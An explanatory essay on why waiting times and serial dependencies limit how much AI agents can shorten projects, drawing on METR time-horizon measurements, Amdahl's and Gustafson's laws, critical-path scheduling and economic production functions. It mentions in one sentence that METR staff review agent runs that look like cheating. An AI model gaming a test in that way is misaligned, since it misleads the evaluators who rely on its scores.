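# Waiting time and serial steps as limits on how much AI agents can speed up work

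## What is the difference between the work in a task and the time it takes?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on its own, using software tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents can now do many jobs that used to take skilled people hours or days, and they can work faster, overnight and in many copies at once. How much sooner a project ends depends on how much of its time went on labor and how much on waiting, such as for paint to dry, a test to run, a delivery to arrive or a document to be signed. An agent that works faster does not by itself shorten those waits.

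Suppose a homeowner wants a garden shed with a light in it. The figures here are invented but ordinary. Drawing a plan and filling in the permit application takes two hours, and the permit office answers after 21 days. Digging and pouring a concrete base takes four hours, and the concrete then needs seven days before it can carry the shed. Putting up the shed takes five hours. Only then does the owner call an electrician, who needs one hour for the wiring but isn't free for ten days. The work takes 12 hours in total, but the light isn't working until day 42.

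The 12 hours are the *working time*, which is the hours of labor in a task, whether people or machines do the work. The 42 days are the *elapsed time*, which is the calendar time from the start of the task to its end, including waits. A *wait* is a stretch of elapsed time in which the task cannot advance, however much labor is available. The shed has three waits, totaling 38 days. They add up rather than overlap because of *serial dependency*, which means that one step cannot start until another has finished. The walls cannot go up until the base has set, and the base cannot be started until the permit is granted.

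If a crew could do all 12 hours of labor in an instant, the owner would save the four days on which somebody works but would still wait 38. Calling the electrician earlier saves more time. The electrician's ten-day wait starts when the owner calls, whether or not the shed is standing, so calling on the day of the pour brings the visit forward to day 34. Nobody works faster and the wait is still ten days, but most of it now overlaps with the curing and the building. The longest chain of dependent steps, called the *critical path*, determines the end date, so a wait outside that chain does not delay the project.

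*Throughput*, the number of tasks finished per unit of time, is different from both the work in a task and the time it takes. A builder with twenty such customers can have twenty bases curing at once and finish twenty sheds in the six weeks, but each customer still waits six weeks. A firm can therefore truthfully report twenty times the output even if none of its customers waits less.

### What causes the waits

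Waits differ in what would shorten them, so it makes sense to sort them by cause.

Some waits come from a physical or biological process, such as concrete setting or cells dividing. Using more agents or faster ones doesn't shorten the wait for a batch already in progress. Paying for a different process, such as a quick-setting concrete mix, sometimes does shorten the wait for later batches. Changing a rule helps only if the old rule required more time than the process needs.

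A long computation, such as a software test or the training of an AI model, is much easier to speed up by spending money on more or faster chips, as long as the calculation can be split among them. Agents can't make the chips run faster, but they may find a way to get the same answer with less calculation.

Work can also wait in a queue for a scarce machine or person, as the light in the shed did. Money can add capacity or buy an earlier place in the queue, and a rule change can let more people do the job. Agents shorten the queue if they can do the scarce person's work themselves, but they lengthen it if they only add more work to it, as can happen with human reviewers.

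It is harder to pay legally for a faster decision by someone else. Faster agents can submit a complete and accurate application sooner and answer questions within minutes, which reduces the number of times a file goes back and forth. Adding more agents helps little. Changing the rules can shorten the wait a lot, for example by setting a deadline for the office that decides.

When a law or contract sets a waiting period, such as a notice period or a window for objections, using more agents or faster ones does not shorten it. Changing the rule would shorten it, and if a contract sets the period, the other party can also agree to a shorter one, possibly in return for payment.

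The last cause is data that accrue only as events happen. Nobody can learn in June whether a roof will leak in winter, or learn this year how many patients will relapse within two years. More funding makes it possible to watch more cases at once, so that enough events occur sooner, and rules can be changed to allow an earlier, indirect sign in place of the event. Agents can learn more from the data that exist, but even many fast agents cannot make the events happen sooner.

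Real projects mix these causes. One example is the nonprofit METR's testing of what AI models can do, described on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff launch an agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, which in theory takes about one day. In practice, they have to restart runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Several people then check the runs that look like cheating and decide the scores. All of this typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR doesn't say how much of that time its staff spend working and how much they spend waiting, but a model that finished every run instantly would shorten the schedule by only about a day.

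### What agents have that people lack

Agents have three advantages over people, and each acts on a different part of the calendar.

Doing each step faster shortens working time. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Much of this speed comes from taking fewer actions, since an agent often writes a program in one go and has less to look up. When the work is on the critical path, doing it faster also brings the end date forward.

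Running more copies of a model mostly raises throughput. It shortens a single project only if the work can be divided among them. For example, METR counts a set of 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people or 1,000 copies of a model could each take one problem. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

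It is easy to underrate how much time an agent can save by working without breaks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, count a month of human work as 167 hours, because people cannot work around the clock. An agent that took as long as a person over each step but never stopped would finish that work in just under seven days. It would also remove idle time that people tend to mistake for necessary waiting. For example, if a computation ends at seven on Friday evening and its owner looks at the result at nine on Monday morning, the owner's absence has delayed the project by 62 hours.

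### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of agents' abilities comes in hours, which makes it easy to misread as elapsed time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that a few very slow people do not dominate. The researchers then ran each agent about eight times per task and fitted a curve to its successes:

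*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the horizon *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The formula does not include the time the agent takes. Thomas Kwa likewise wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that models' horizon is "the amount of serial human labor they can replace" at that success rate, and that it does not measure how long a model can run on its own.

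*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, update of November 20, 2026) reports that public models currently have horizons of up to 27 hours, a little over three working days for a person, on tasks with checkable answers. Horizons double about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase per year. If that pace held, the horizon would pass a month of working time around September 2027.

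The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the older task suite had too few long tasks left to separate strong models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With such an error, the true value behind a 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that going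 from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

### Why 27 hours is not a number of days

Even an exact horizon would not show how long a project would take. An agent that works four times as fast as a person would finish a 27-hour task in under seven hours if it succeeded, but it would fail half the time, and someone would have to check which attempts had failed. For an 80% success rate, the horizons in the 2025 paper were four to six times shorter, which would reduce a 27-hour horizon to about five to seven hours.

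The working time also depends on who would otherwise do the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave real software issues from their own organization to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A model's horizon is closer to the contractor's time, so a horizon of 27 hours does not mean the model can do tasks that take an experienced employee 27 hours.

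But the main reason is that METR's tasks are self-contained. None requires cooperating with other people or agents, and the surroundings mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them. Of the six causes of waiting, that leaves little besides computation. This is sensible in a test of ability, since three weeks spent waiting for a permit would not show how hard a task was, but it means the horizon carries almost no information about waits. Suppose two programming projects each take 20 hours of work. In one, automatic tests check every change within seconds, while in the other a customer has to approve four successive versions and takes a week over each. An agent might finish the first in an afternoon but need a month for the second, and another doubling of the horizon would not shorten the customer's reviews.

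Figures from inside companies suggest that the gap between test tasks and ordinary work is wide, although waiting is only one possible reason for it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the reported ones. The extrapolation may explain part of that difference, and the need for judgment probably explains some of it too. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

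In his January note, Kwa wrote that estimating a research speedup from a horizon would require measuring how long a person working with an AI spends prompting it, waiting for its output, checking that output and writing code by hand.

### Does the clock run while a tester waits?

The human times behind METR's horizon seem to include waiting as well as labor, such as the twenty minutes a tester might spend watching a program run. Kwa and colleagues state no rule for counting such waits, but they use the recorded duration of each attempt, and one version of their main chart is labeled "human expert clock-time". There is little doubt that waiting counts in the seven hardest machine-learning tasks. Testers had a fixed limit of eight hours, including any time spent on training runs. The tasks include fine-tuning a small language model (training it further on new examples) and using small training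 runs to predict the best settings for a larger one. The official length of such a task therefore mixes labor with machine time, in unknown proportions.

This fits a little awkwardly with what the measure is meant to capture. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who co-wrote the paper, offered the number of actions a task requires as one intuition for what task length captures, though he said the idea was hard to pin down. Waiting for a program to finish adds time but no actions. Machine time still sets a minimum time for an agent on the same hardware. If training runs take three of the eight hours, an agent that thinks instantly still needs three hours, unless it finds a way to run less.

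METR's more recent *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a different unit, "active human time". Participants had eight active hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, working with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 active hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. The word "active" suggests that time spent only waiting does not count. If so, 1.8 is a ratio of working times, and total elapsed time fell by the same factor only if the time spent on test runs of the script did too.

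## How much faster does a project get if only the work speeds up?

If the labor were instant, the garden shed would take 38 days instead of 42. The *speedup*, which is the old elapsed time divided by the new, would be only about 1.1.

A short formula gives the speedup of any project in which one part gets faster and the rest doesn't. Suppose the project took a time *T*, and a share *p* of that time went on the part that gets faster. That part took *pT*. Once it runs *g* times as fast it takes *pT*/*g*, while everything else still takes (1 − *p*)*T*. Dividing the old total by the new one cancels out *T*:

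speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*g*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As *g* grows, *p*/*g* shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *p*). That limit depends only on the *serial share*, 1 − *p*, the fraction of the time that faster or additional agents do not shorten.

The blog post *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* explains the law with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Pre-cut vegetables reduce the chopping to one minute, but the meal takes only 23% less time. In the formula, *p* is 0.25 and *g* is 15, which gives a speedup of 1.30. Even instant chopping would raise the speedup to only 1.33.

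| Share of time sped up (*p*) | 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 3.08 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

If agents do the work twice as fast, the whole project speeds up by about the same amount whether that work took 90% or 99% of the original time. If they do it 100 times as fast, the project speeds up about 9 times in the first case and 50 times in the second. As agents get faster, the overall speedup therefore depends less on their exact speed and more on the serial share, the part of the original time that doesn't shrink.

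The law also explains why a very large speedup in one step can produce only a small one overall. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies it to chip design. If generating the design takes 20% of the time, a generator that is 20 times as fast speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235, and no generator, however fast, could raise that above 1.25. Wang also cites Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, which reported speeding up one selected workflow by a factor of up to 50. If that workflow took up 20% of a project, a 50-fold speedup would make the whole project 1.24 times as fast.

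Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against building computers from many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were "housekeeping" (managing data), which apparently had to run in sequence, and that share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a specialized machine might halve it but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that many processors could be at most five to seven times as fast as one. His paper contains no equations, but the formula gives about the same answer, since halving the serial share to 20% limits the speedup to 5 times and cutting it to a third, or 13%, limits it to 7.5 times.

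### Only the critical path counts

In the kitchen, the steps happen one after another, so each step's share of the total time is easy to work out. In most projects, several activities happen at once, and their durations add up to more than the elapsed time. Denning (1988), in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, derives Amdahl's law from the longest chain of program steps that must run one after another. The program cannot finish before that chain does, however many processors share the other steps. The equivalent in a project is the critical path, so *p* has to be a share of the time on the critical path.

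The chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed the standard way of finding that path in the late 1950s, for construction projects. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, start by listing every job and what must come before it. Waiting for a delivery counts as a job too. A job can start as soon as the last of the jobs it depends on has finished, so they work forward through the list to find the earliest possible date for each job and for the end of the project. They then work backward from that end date to find the latest date by which each job must be done. If a job has exactly as much time available as it needs, it is critical, and any delay to it delays the project. Other jobs have slack, or *float*, which *Ten Best Practices*, from the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guide, defines as the time an activity can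 slip before the estimated finish date moves.

Suppose a company is building a machine that needs its own software. In branch A, designing the hardware takes 20 days of work, the parts then take 30 days to arrive, and assembly takes another 5 days of work. In branch B, a second team writes the software at the same time, which takes 45 days of work. When both branches are done, the machine has to run for 10 days as a test.

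Branch A finishes on day 55 and branch B on day 45. The test can start on day 55, so the project ends on day 65. The software has ten days of float, and the critical path runs through design, delivery, assembly and test. The table shows what happens if parts of the project get faster.

| What changes | Branch A | Branch B | Whole project, with test | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 days | 45 days | 65 days | 1 |
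| Only the software work is 10 times as fast | 55 | 4.5 | 65 | 1 |
| All work is 10 times as fast | 32.5 | 4.5 | 42.5 | 1.53 |
| All work is instant | 30 | 0 | 40 | 1.63 |
| Delivery takes 3 days, work as before | 28 | 45 | 55 | 1.18 |
| Delivery takes 3 days and all work is 10 times as fast | 5.5 | 4.5 | 15.5 | 4.19 |

The software is the largest piece of work in the project, and writing it ten times as fast saves the company 40.5 days of labor. But the machine isn't ready a day sooner, because the software was never holding it up.

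Amdahl's law gives the wrong answer here if *p* includes activities off the critical path. All the activities total 110 days, of which 70 are work, so *p* would be 64%. With work ten times as fast, the law would then predict a speedup of 2.34 and a finish on day 28, two days before the parts could arrive even if the company ordered them on the first day. On the critical path, work makes up only 25 of the 65 days, or 38%, which gives the correct speedup of 1.53.

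Even with the right share, the law holds only while the same path stays the longest. If the company cuts the delivery from 30 days to 3 without speeding up the work, the project ends only 10 days sooner, not 27. After the first 10 days of savings, the path through the software becomes the longest, and the other 17 only add float to branch A.

Faster work alone saves 22.5 days and faster delivery alone saves 10, but the two together save 49.5, as the last row of the table shows. Once agents have cut the software work to 4.5 days, cutting 27 days from the delivery shortens the whole project by 27 days. A company that has adopted agents therefore has more reason to pay for express shipping, and one that has already shortened its waits saves more time by using agents.

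These figures assume that the machine passes its test the first time. If it fails, the repair counts as work and speeds up too, but testing it again means another ten-day wait. With work ten times as fast, one extra failure would use up almost half of the 22.5 days saved. This could easily happen if agents write software faster but with more mistakes.

### How much of a real project is critical?

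When Kelley and Walker tried the method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Of the 156 design and delivery items that could hold up construction, seven were critical, and the company's regular schedulers, working separately, had missed three of those seven. According to the calculation, the project could finish two months earlier than planned at no extra cost, and another two months earlier for 1% more in variable direct costs, because only a few jobs needed to go faster.

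If AI agents sped up jobs at random, nine out of ten of those speedups would make no difference to the end date. But a company that knows which jobs are critical can get a large part of the possible gain by speeding up just those, at least at first. As the schedule gets shorter, more jobs become critical. When an audience member asked whether a new critical path might replace the old one, Walker answered that compressing the schedule adds critical paths without entirely removing the old one.

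Better planning can also shorten a project even when nobody works faster. DuPont's Louisville plant had to shut down regularly for maintenance, and switching to the method cut the average shutdown from 125 hours to 93. Kelley and Walker attribute this mainly to the better analysis, and expected that speeding up the critical jobs would bring the time down to 78 hours. The drop to 93 hours is a speedup of 1.34, not far below the 1.53 that tenfold faster work achieves in the machine example. In 1959, analyzing a project took between a day and six weeks. Agents could presumably update the plan every time a delivery slips, if they have accurate information about what depends on what.

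GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration* lists other ways to shorten a schedule, with their side effects. One is fast tracking, which means overlapping steps that would normally follow one another. The machine company could order its parts halfway through the design, on day 10. They would arrive on day 40, branch A would finish on day 45, and the project would end on day 55. That saves as much time as cutting the delivery to three days, but the company may find on day 20 that it has ordered the wrong parts. Amdahl's law does not account for this option, because it takes the order of the steps as given. GAO advises recalculating the critical path after any such change.

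### Doing a bigger project in the same time

The best-known objection to Amdahl's law is that people rarely use a faster machine to do exactly what they did before. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, argued that problems generally grow to use the available computing power. A scientist who gets a bigger computer runs a more detailed simulation and still waits about as long for the result. Gustafson therefore proposed holding the running time constant and asking how much longer the larger problem would have taken on a single processor. If *s′* is the serial share of the time on the new machine and *N* is the number of processors, then

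scaled speedup = *s′* + (1 − *s′*)*N*

Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories measured scaled speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on three physics problems, using a machine with 1,024 processors. By Amdahl's formula, a serial share of 1% would limit such a machine to a speedup of 91.

The same reasoning applies to agents. A market researcher might spend ten days waiting for survey responses and then ten days analyzing them. With agents that work ten times as fast, she could finish the same study in 11 days, a speedup of 1.82. Or she could still spend ten days on analysis and do ten times as much of it. Without agents, that larger study would have taken 110 days, so the scaled speedup is 5.5. Both numbers are correct, but her client gets the larger study on day 20, the same day the smaller one would have arrived without agents.

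The two formulas are consistent. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argued that they are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstandings. In the example, the larger study would take 110 days without agents, 10 of them spent waiting. Putting that 9% serial share into Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 5.5. The formulas differ in which project's time they describe and in whether the serial share is measured before or after the change.

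Gustafson mixes up the two shares in his own article. He reports serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8% and asks how the measured speedups were possible, since Amdahl's formula would allow only about 110 to 200. But those percentages roughly match the measured speedups if they are shares of the time on the 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula requires shares of the time on a single processor, which would have been far smaller.

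The usefulness of a scaled speedup depends on how useful the extra work is. Ten times as much analysis seldom makes a result ten times as good. Denning makes a similar point about computing. If the number of operations grows with the square of a problem's size, solving a problem twice as large in the same time takes four times as many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, reads Gustafson's argument as a case for handling more routine problems in the same time. That raises throughput but does little for someone waiting for a particular answer, unless the extra work makes some of the waiting unnecessary.

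### When extra labor replaces some of the waiting

Extra labor can sometimes shrink the slow part of a project. A team with plenty of labor can simulate a design before building it, or analyze old data more thoroughly and run fewer new experiments. Amdahl's law does not account for this because it assumes the slow part stays the same size however much labor is available.

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs yields. A common one is

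*Y* = [*b·L^r* + (1 − *b*)·*K^r*]^(1/*r*)

Here *Y* is output per year, *L* is labor, including the work of agents, and *K* is the slow input, such as laboratory equipment or computing power. The weight *b* is roughly the share of tasks that labor performs, and *r* measures how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert *r* into the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − *r*). This is called a constant-elasticity function because the elasticity is the same at all levels of *L* and *K*.

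Suppose both inputs equal 1 today, so output is also 1, and labor then grows while *K* stays at 1. If *r* is below zero, *L^r* shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so the first term disappears and output approaches a ceiling of (1 − *b*)^(1/*r*). At *r* = −1 the formula becomes 1/(*b*/*L* + (1 − *b*)), which is Amdahl's law with *b* in place of *p* and *L* in place of *g*. If *r* is zero or higher, output has no ceiling.

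| *r* | Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if *b* is 25% | Ceiling if *b* is 50% | Ceiling if *b* is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 2 |
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.05 | 5.66 | 32 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.21 | 32 | 1,024 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17.8 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

These are ceilings on output per year. A ceiling of 32 means that a field could make up to 32 times as much progress in a year, not necessarily that any single delivery or experiment in it would be 32 times faster.

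The ceiling is extremely sensitive to *r* when *r* is close to zero, and nobody knows *r* very precisely. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports economic estimates of *r* from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling anywhere from about 2 to about 100 at equal weights. For AI research, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates an elasticity of either 2.58 or about zero, depending on the model specification.

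Forethought also gives reasons not to trust the formula at such extremes. Economists typically estimate *r* from situations where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, but agents might increase the labor supply many thousandfold. Inputs also tend to replace each other more easily in estimates over longer periods, possibly because firms need time to find methods that suit the new mix. Forethought suggests that fast agents could work out such methods in days or weeks. That seems plausible for software, but less so where a method requires new equipment or someone's permission.

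For moderate increases in labor, though, the disagreement matters much less than the ceilings suggest. With equal weights and ten times as much labor, output rises by a factor of 1.8 at *r* = −1, 2.8 at *r* = −0.2 and 3.2 at *r* = 0, so the choice of *r* makes less than a twofold difference. With a thousand times as much labor, the factors are 2, 10 and 32. At all three values of *r*, output grows much less than labor does.

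Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a version of the model in which the scarce input is people. AI can do a share α of research tasks, and the researchers who used to do them move to the tasks that remain. If the supply of AI labor is unlimited, output can rise by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is zero, so that every task is needed in a fixed proportion, this is Amdahl's ceiling again. With half of all tasks automated, the ceiling is 2. At the value Tadepalli uses in his calibration, 0.61, it is 5.9.

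In the earlier formula, Amdahl's law corresponded to an elasticity of 0.5, and an elasticity of zero would have meant no gain. The results differ because in Tadepalli's model, people freed by automation add to the scarce input, the labor available for the remaining tasks, whereas in the earlier formula extra labor cannot turn into more laboratory equipment. An elasticity estimated for one model therefore shouldn't be used in the other. In practice, it also matters whether a firm's own staff can help with its bottleneck, as they can with checking results but not with a curing time.

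### How much of the waiting is necessary?

A ceiling calculated with these formulas is only as accurate as the serial share used to calculate it. Published shares usually come from records of how people spend their time now, but the formulas require the least time the slow steps could take, which hardly anyone measures.

The serial time measured in a project can be much longer than the serial time it needs. DuPont's maintenance shutdowns averaged 125 hours, but 32 of those hours turned out to be unnecessary. In computing, Amdahl regarded the 40% of instructions spent on housekeeping as nearly constant and thought it highly improbable that this share could be cut to a third of its size. By 1988, according to Denning, the Sandia group had achieved speedups of more than 500 even on problems of fixed size, which is possible only if the serial share is about 0.1% or less. The serial share had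 seemed to be a property of computers, but it depended partly on how people programmed them. The Sandia problems were physics problems that divide up well, and Denning did not expect the result to extend to every kind of program.

A small error in estimating the serial share matters most when the share is small. If someone estimates it at 10% and the true minimum is 5%, the maximum speedup is 20x instead of 10x. If the estimate is 60% and the true minimum is 55%, the maximum only rises from 1.67x to 1.82x.

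The share of time people spend on each task also changes once they start using agents. Suppose a programmer spends half her time writing code and half on other things, and agents make the coding ten times as fast. If she does the same amount of everything as before, her work goes 1.82 times as fast, and coding now takes up 9% of her time. Someone who surveys her afterwards and puts that 9% into Amdahl's law will conclude that the agents sped her up by a factor of only 1.09. She would probably also change how much of each task she does. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* models how AI affects researchers' productivity. In its model, people move hours away from coding as it gets faster if coding and their other tasks complement each other, and toward it if coding can replace the other tasks.

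Many waits have causes other than habit and may persist even after someone looks at them closely. Many bottlenecks remain after years of attempts to remove them. Amdahl wrote about bottlenecks in computers, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." Agents can also create new waits, for example by producing more than the available testing equipment can handle.

Even in the machine example, the ceiling depends on why the delivery takes 30 days, which isn't in the schedule. With instant work, the project takes 40 days, including the 30 for delivery. If the supplier needs 30 days to make the parts, agents can never speed up the project by more than a factor of 1.63. If the parts are in a warehouse and could arrive in three days, but the company has always chosen the cheapest shipping, the project could take 13 days and the ceiling is a factor of 5. The company's records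 would show a 30-day delivery in both cases, so someone would have to ask the supplier.

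## What can many agents working in parallel shorten?

A company can also run more agents instead of faster ones. The machine project described earlier has 70 days of work, a 30-day delivery and a 10-day test. If one team did everything, it would design the hardware, order the parts and write software until they arrived. It would finish its work on day 70, and the project would end on day 80, after the test. With two teams, one for hardware and one for software, the project would end on day 65. Adding more teams would not bring that date forward unless someone found a way to split the design or the assembly.

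Computer scientists describe such limits with two quantities. The *work* *W* is the project's total working time, and the *span* *S* is the length of its critical path. With *P* equally fast workers, the elapsed time *T* satisfies

*T* ≥ max(*W*/*P*, *S*)

*P* workers can do at most *P* hours of work in an hour, so *W* hours of work takes them at least *W*/*P* hours. The work also can't take less time than its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order.

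There is an upper limit too, which Princeton University's *parallel schedules* gives for any team in which nobody stands idle while a task is ready to start:

*T* ≤ *W*/*P* + *S*

Course slides from MIT (2024) contain a short proof. All the workers can be busy for a total of at most *W*/*P*, because by then the work is done. The rest of the time, some workers are idle, which means every task that is ready is already being worked on. The longest remaining chain is therefore getting shorter, and this can go on for at most *S*. The argument still holds if the chain includes waits, such as for a delivery, because they pass whether or not a worker is free.

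Suppose a project contains 1,000 hours of work and its longest chain takes 40 hours.

| Agents | Shortest possible time | Longest time if no agent idles needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 hours | 240 hours |
| 25 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 | 40 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 41 |

Going from 5 agents to 25 saves at least 120 hours. Going from 25 to 1,000 saves at most 40.

Both limits ignore the time it takes to hand out tasks and combine the results, and both assume that the tasks and their order are fixed. *Lecture 2 Notes* (Westrick, 2025) represents the history of a computation as a graph, with an arrow wherever one instruction had to come before another. Nobody can draw such a graph for a research project beforehand, because the results determine which experiments come next.

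### When each result decides the next test

Suppose a program became slow somewhere in its last 64 versions, and testing one version takes a day. An engineer who can run one test at a time starts with version 32. If it is slow, the problem began in one of the first 32 versions; otherwise, it began in one of the last 32. Each test halves the number of candidates, so she finds the version that introduced the problem after six days. An agent that chose each test instantly would also take six days.

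With three test machines, she can try versions 16, 32 and 48 on the first day. That leaves 16 candidates, then 4 after the second day and 1 after the third. She needs the results of each batch of tests, or *round*, to choose the next. With *k* tests per round, she divides the remaining candidates into *k* + 1 groups, so the search is log₂(*k* + 1) times as fast as running one test at a time.

| Tests per day | Days | Tests in total | Speedup |
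|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| 63 | 1 | 63 | 6 |

Saving the first three days requires three extra tests. Saving a fourth requires five more, and a fifth requires another 49. In a search among about a million versions, running 1,023 tests a day would cut the time from 20 days to 2, but finishing in one day would require more than a million tests.

The same formula applies to any chain of yes-or-no tests in which each result determines the next test. A team can run the first test at the same time as both tests that might follow it, which covers two steps with three tests. Covering three steps takes seven tests, and covering *m* steps takes 2^*m* − 1. If each test has ten possible results, covering just two steps takes 11 tests.

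Some searches can be done in a single round of tests. Suppose exactly one of 64 blood samples is contaminated, each test takes a day, and the laboratory can test mixtures of several samples. It numbers the samples from 0 to 63 in six-digit binary and prepares one mixture for each digit position, containing every sample with a 1 in that position. A mixture tests positive if the contaminated sample's number has a 1 in that position and negative otherwise, so the six results together identify the sample. The laboratory can run all six tests on the same day because the choice of mixtures doesn't depend on any result. Halving the candidates one test at a time would also take six tests, but spread over six days. Repeated measurements to average out noise can be run in parallel just as easily.

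Many experiments fall in between. For example, a company comparing several versions of a web page wants to find the best one without showing the worse ones to too many visitors. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, or a batched bandit problem if results come in only at the end of each round. In the standard version with a few options, the company can do nearly as well by adjusting only between rounds as it would by adjusting after every visitor. The number of rounds it needs grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of visitors. For a million visitors, about four or five rounds are enough.

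How long a project has to take therefore depends less on the number of experiments than on how often a result would change the choice of the next one. If agents can predict some results well enough to skip those experiments, they remove rounds. Extra test machines can also remove rounds, but only at a rapidly rising cost.

### What to do while a test runs

The forum post *Agent level parallelism* considers simulated human researchers who think 1,000 times as fast as people, and argues that waiting for experiments would slow them down less than one might expect. While they wait, they could refine their theory, plan the next experiment, or hand their computing power over to the current one. The post has no data, and its suggestions save different amounts of time. Switching to another project raises throughput but doesn't finish the first project sooner. Planning ahead saves time if the planning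 would otherwise have come after the result, and an agent can prepare a plan for each likely result while the test is running. Handing over computing power helps only a little if the experiment already has most of it. If the agents use a fifth of the chips, giving up that fifth makes the experiment at most 1.25 times as fast.

A bolder option is to start the next step on a guess. Suppose a test takes seven days and the step after it takes ten days and costs $500 a day. There is an 80% chance that the result will confirm the step as planned. If the company starts the step immediately and the guess is right, it finishes seven days sooner. If the guess is wrong, it has wasted $3,500 but is no later than if it had waited. On average, it saves 5.6 days and wastes $700, or $125 for each day saved. If the step costs *r* per day and the guess is right with probability *q*, the price of an expected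 day saved is

*r*(1 − *q*)/*q*

At even odds, each day saved costs $500, and at a 20% chance of being right it costs $2,000. If the next step needs only agent labor at $5 a day, the 20% guess costs $20 per day saved. When agents are this cheap, it is worth acting on guesses that are probably wrong, as long as the early start doesn't take up a scarce machine. Companies can also accept a high price when each day is valuable enough, as vaccine makers did when they ran stages of development in parallel during the COVID-19 pandemic.

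A series of guesses that build on each other is less likely to be right than a single guess. If each of five guesses is 80% likely to be right, all five are right only 33% of the time. A wrong guess can also cause delay if someone has to undo the work based on it. In the example, the expected time saving disappears if undoing that work takes 28 days.

Running duplicate tests can shorten a round, which ends only when its slowest test does. Suppose a round has 20 tests that normally take a day, but each has a 5% chance of taking five days because a machine fails. There is a 64% chance that at least one test is slow, and the average round takes 3.6 days. Running two copies of every test and using whichever finishes first cuts the average to 1.2 days, but doubles the number of tests run. Starting a second copy only of tests that are still unfinished after a day cuts it to 1.8 days, with an average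 of just one extra test per round. Duplicates don't help if both copies are slow for the same reason, such as a bug in the experiment.

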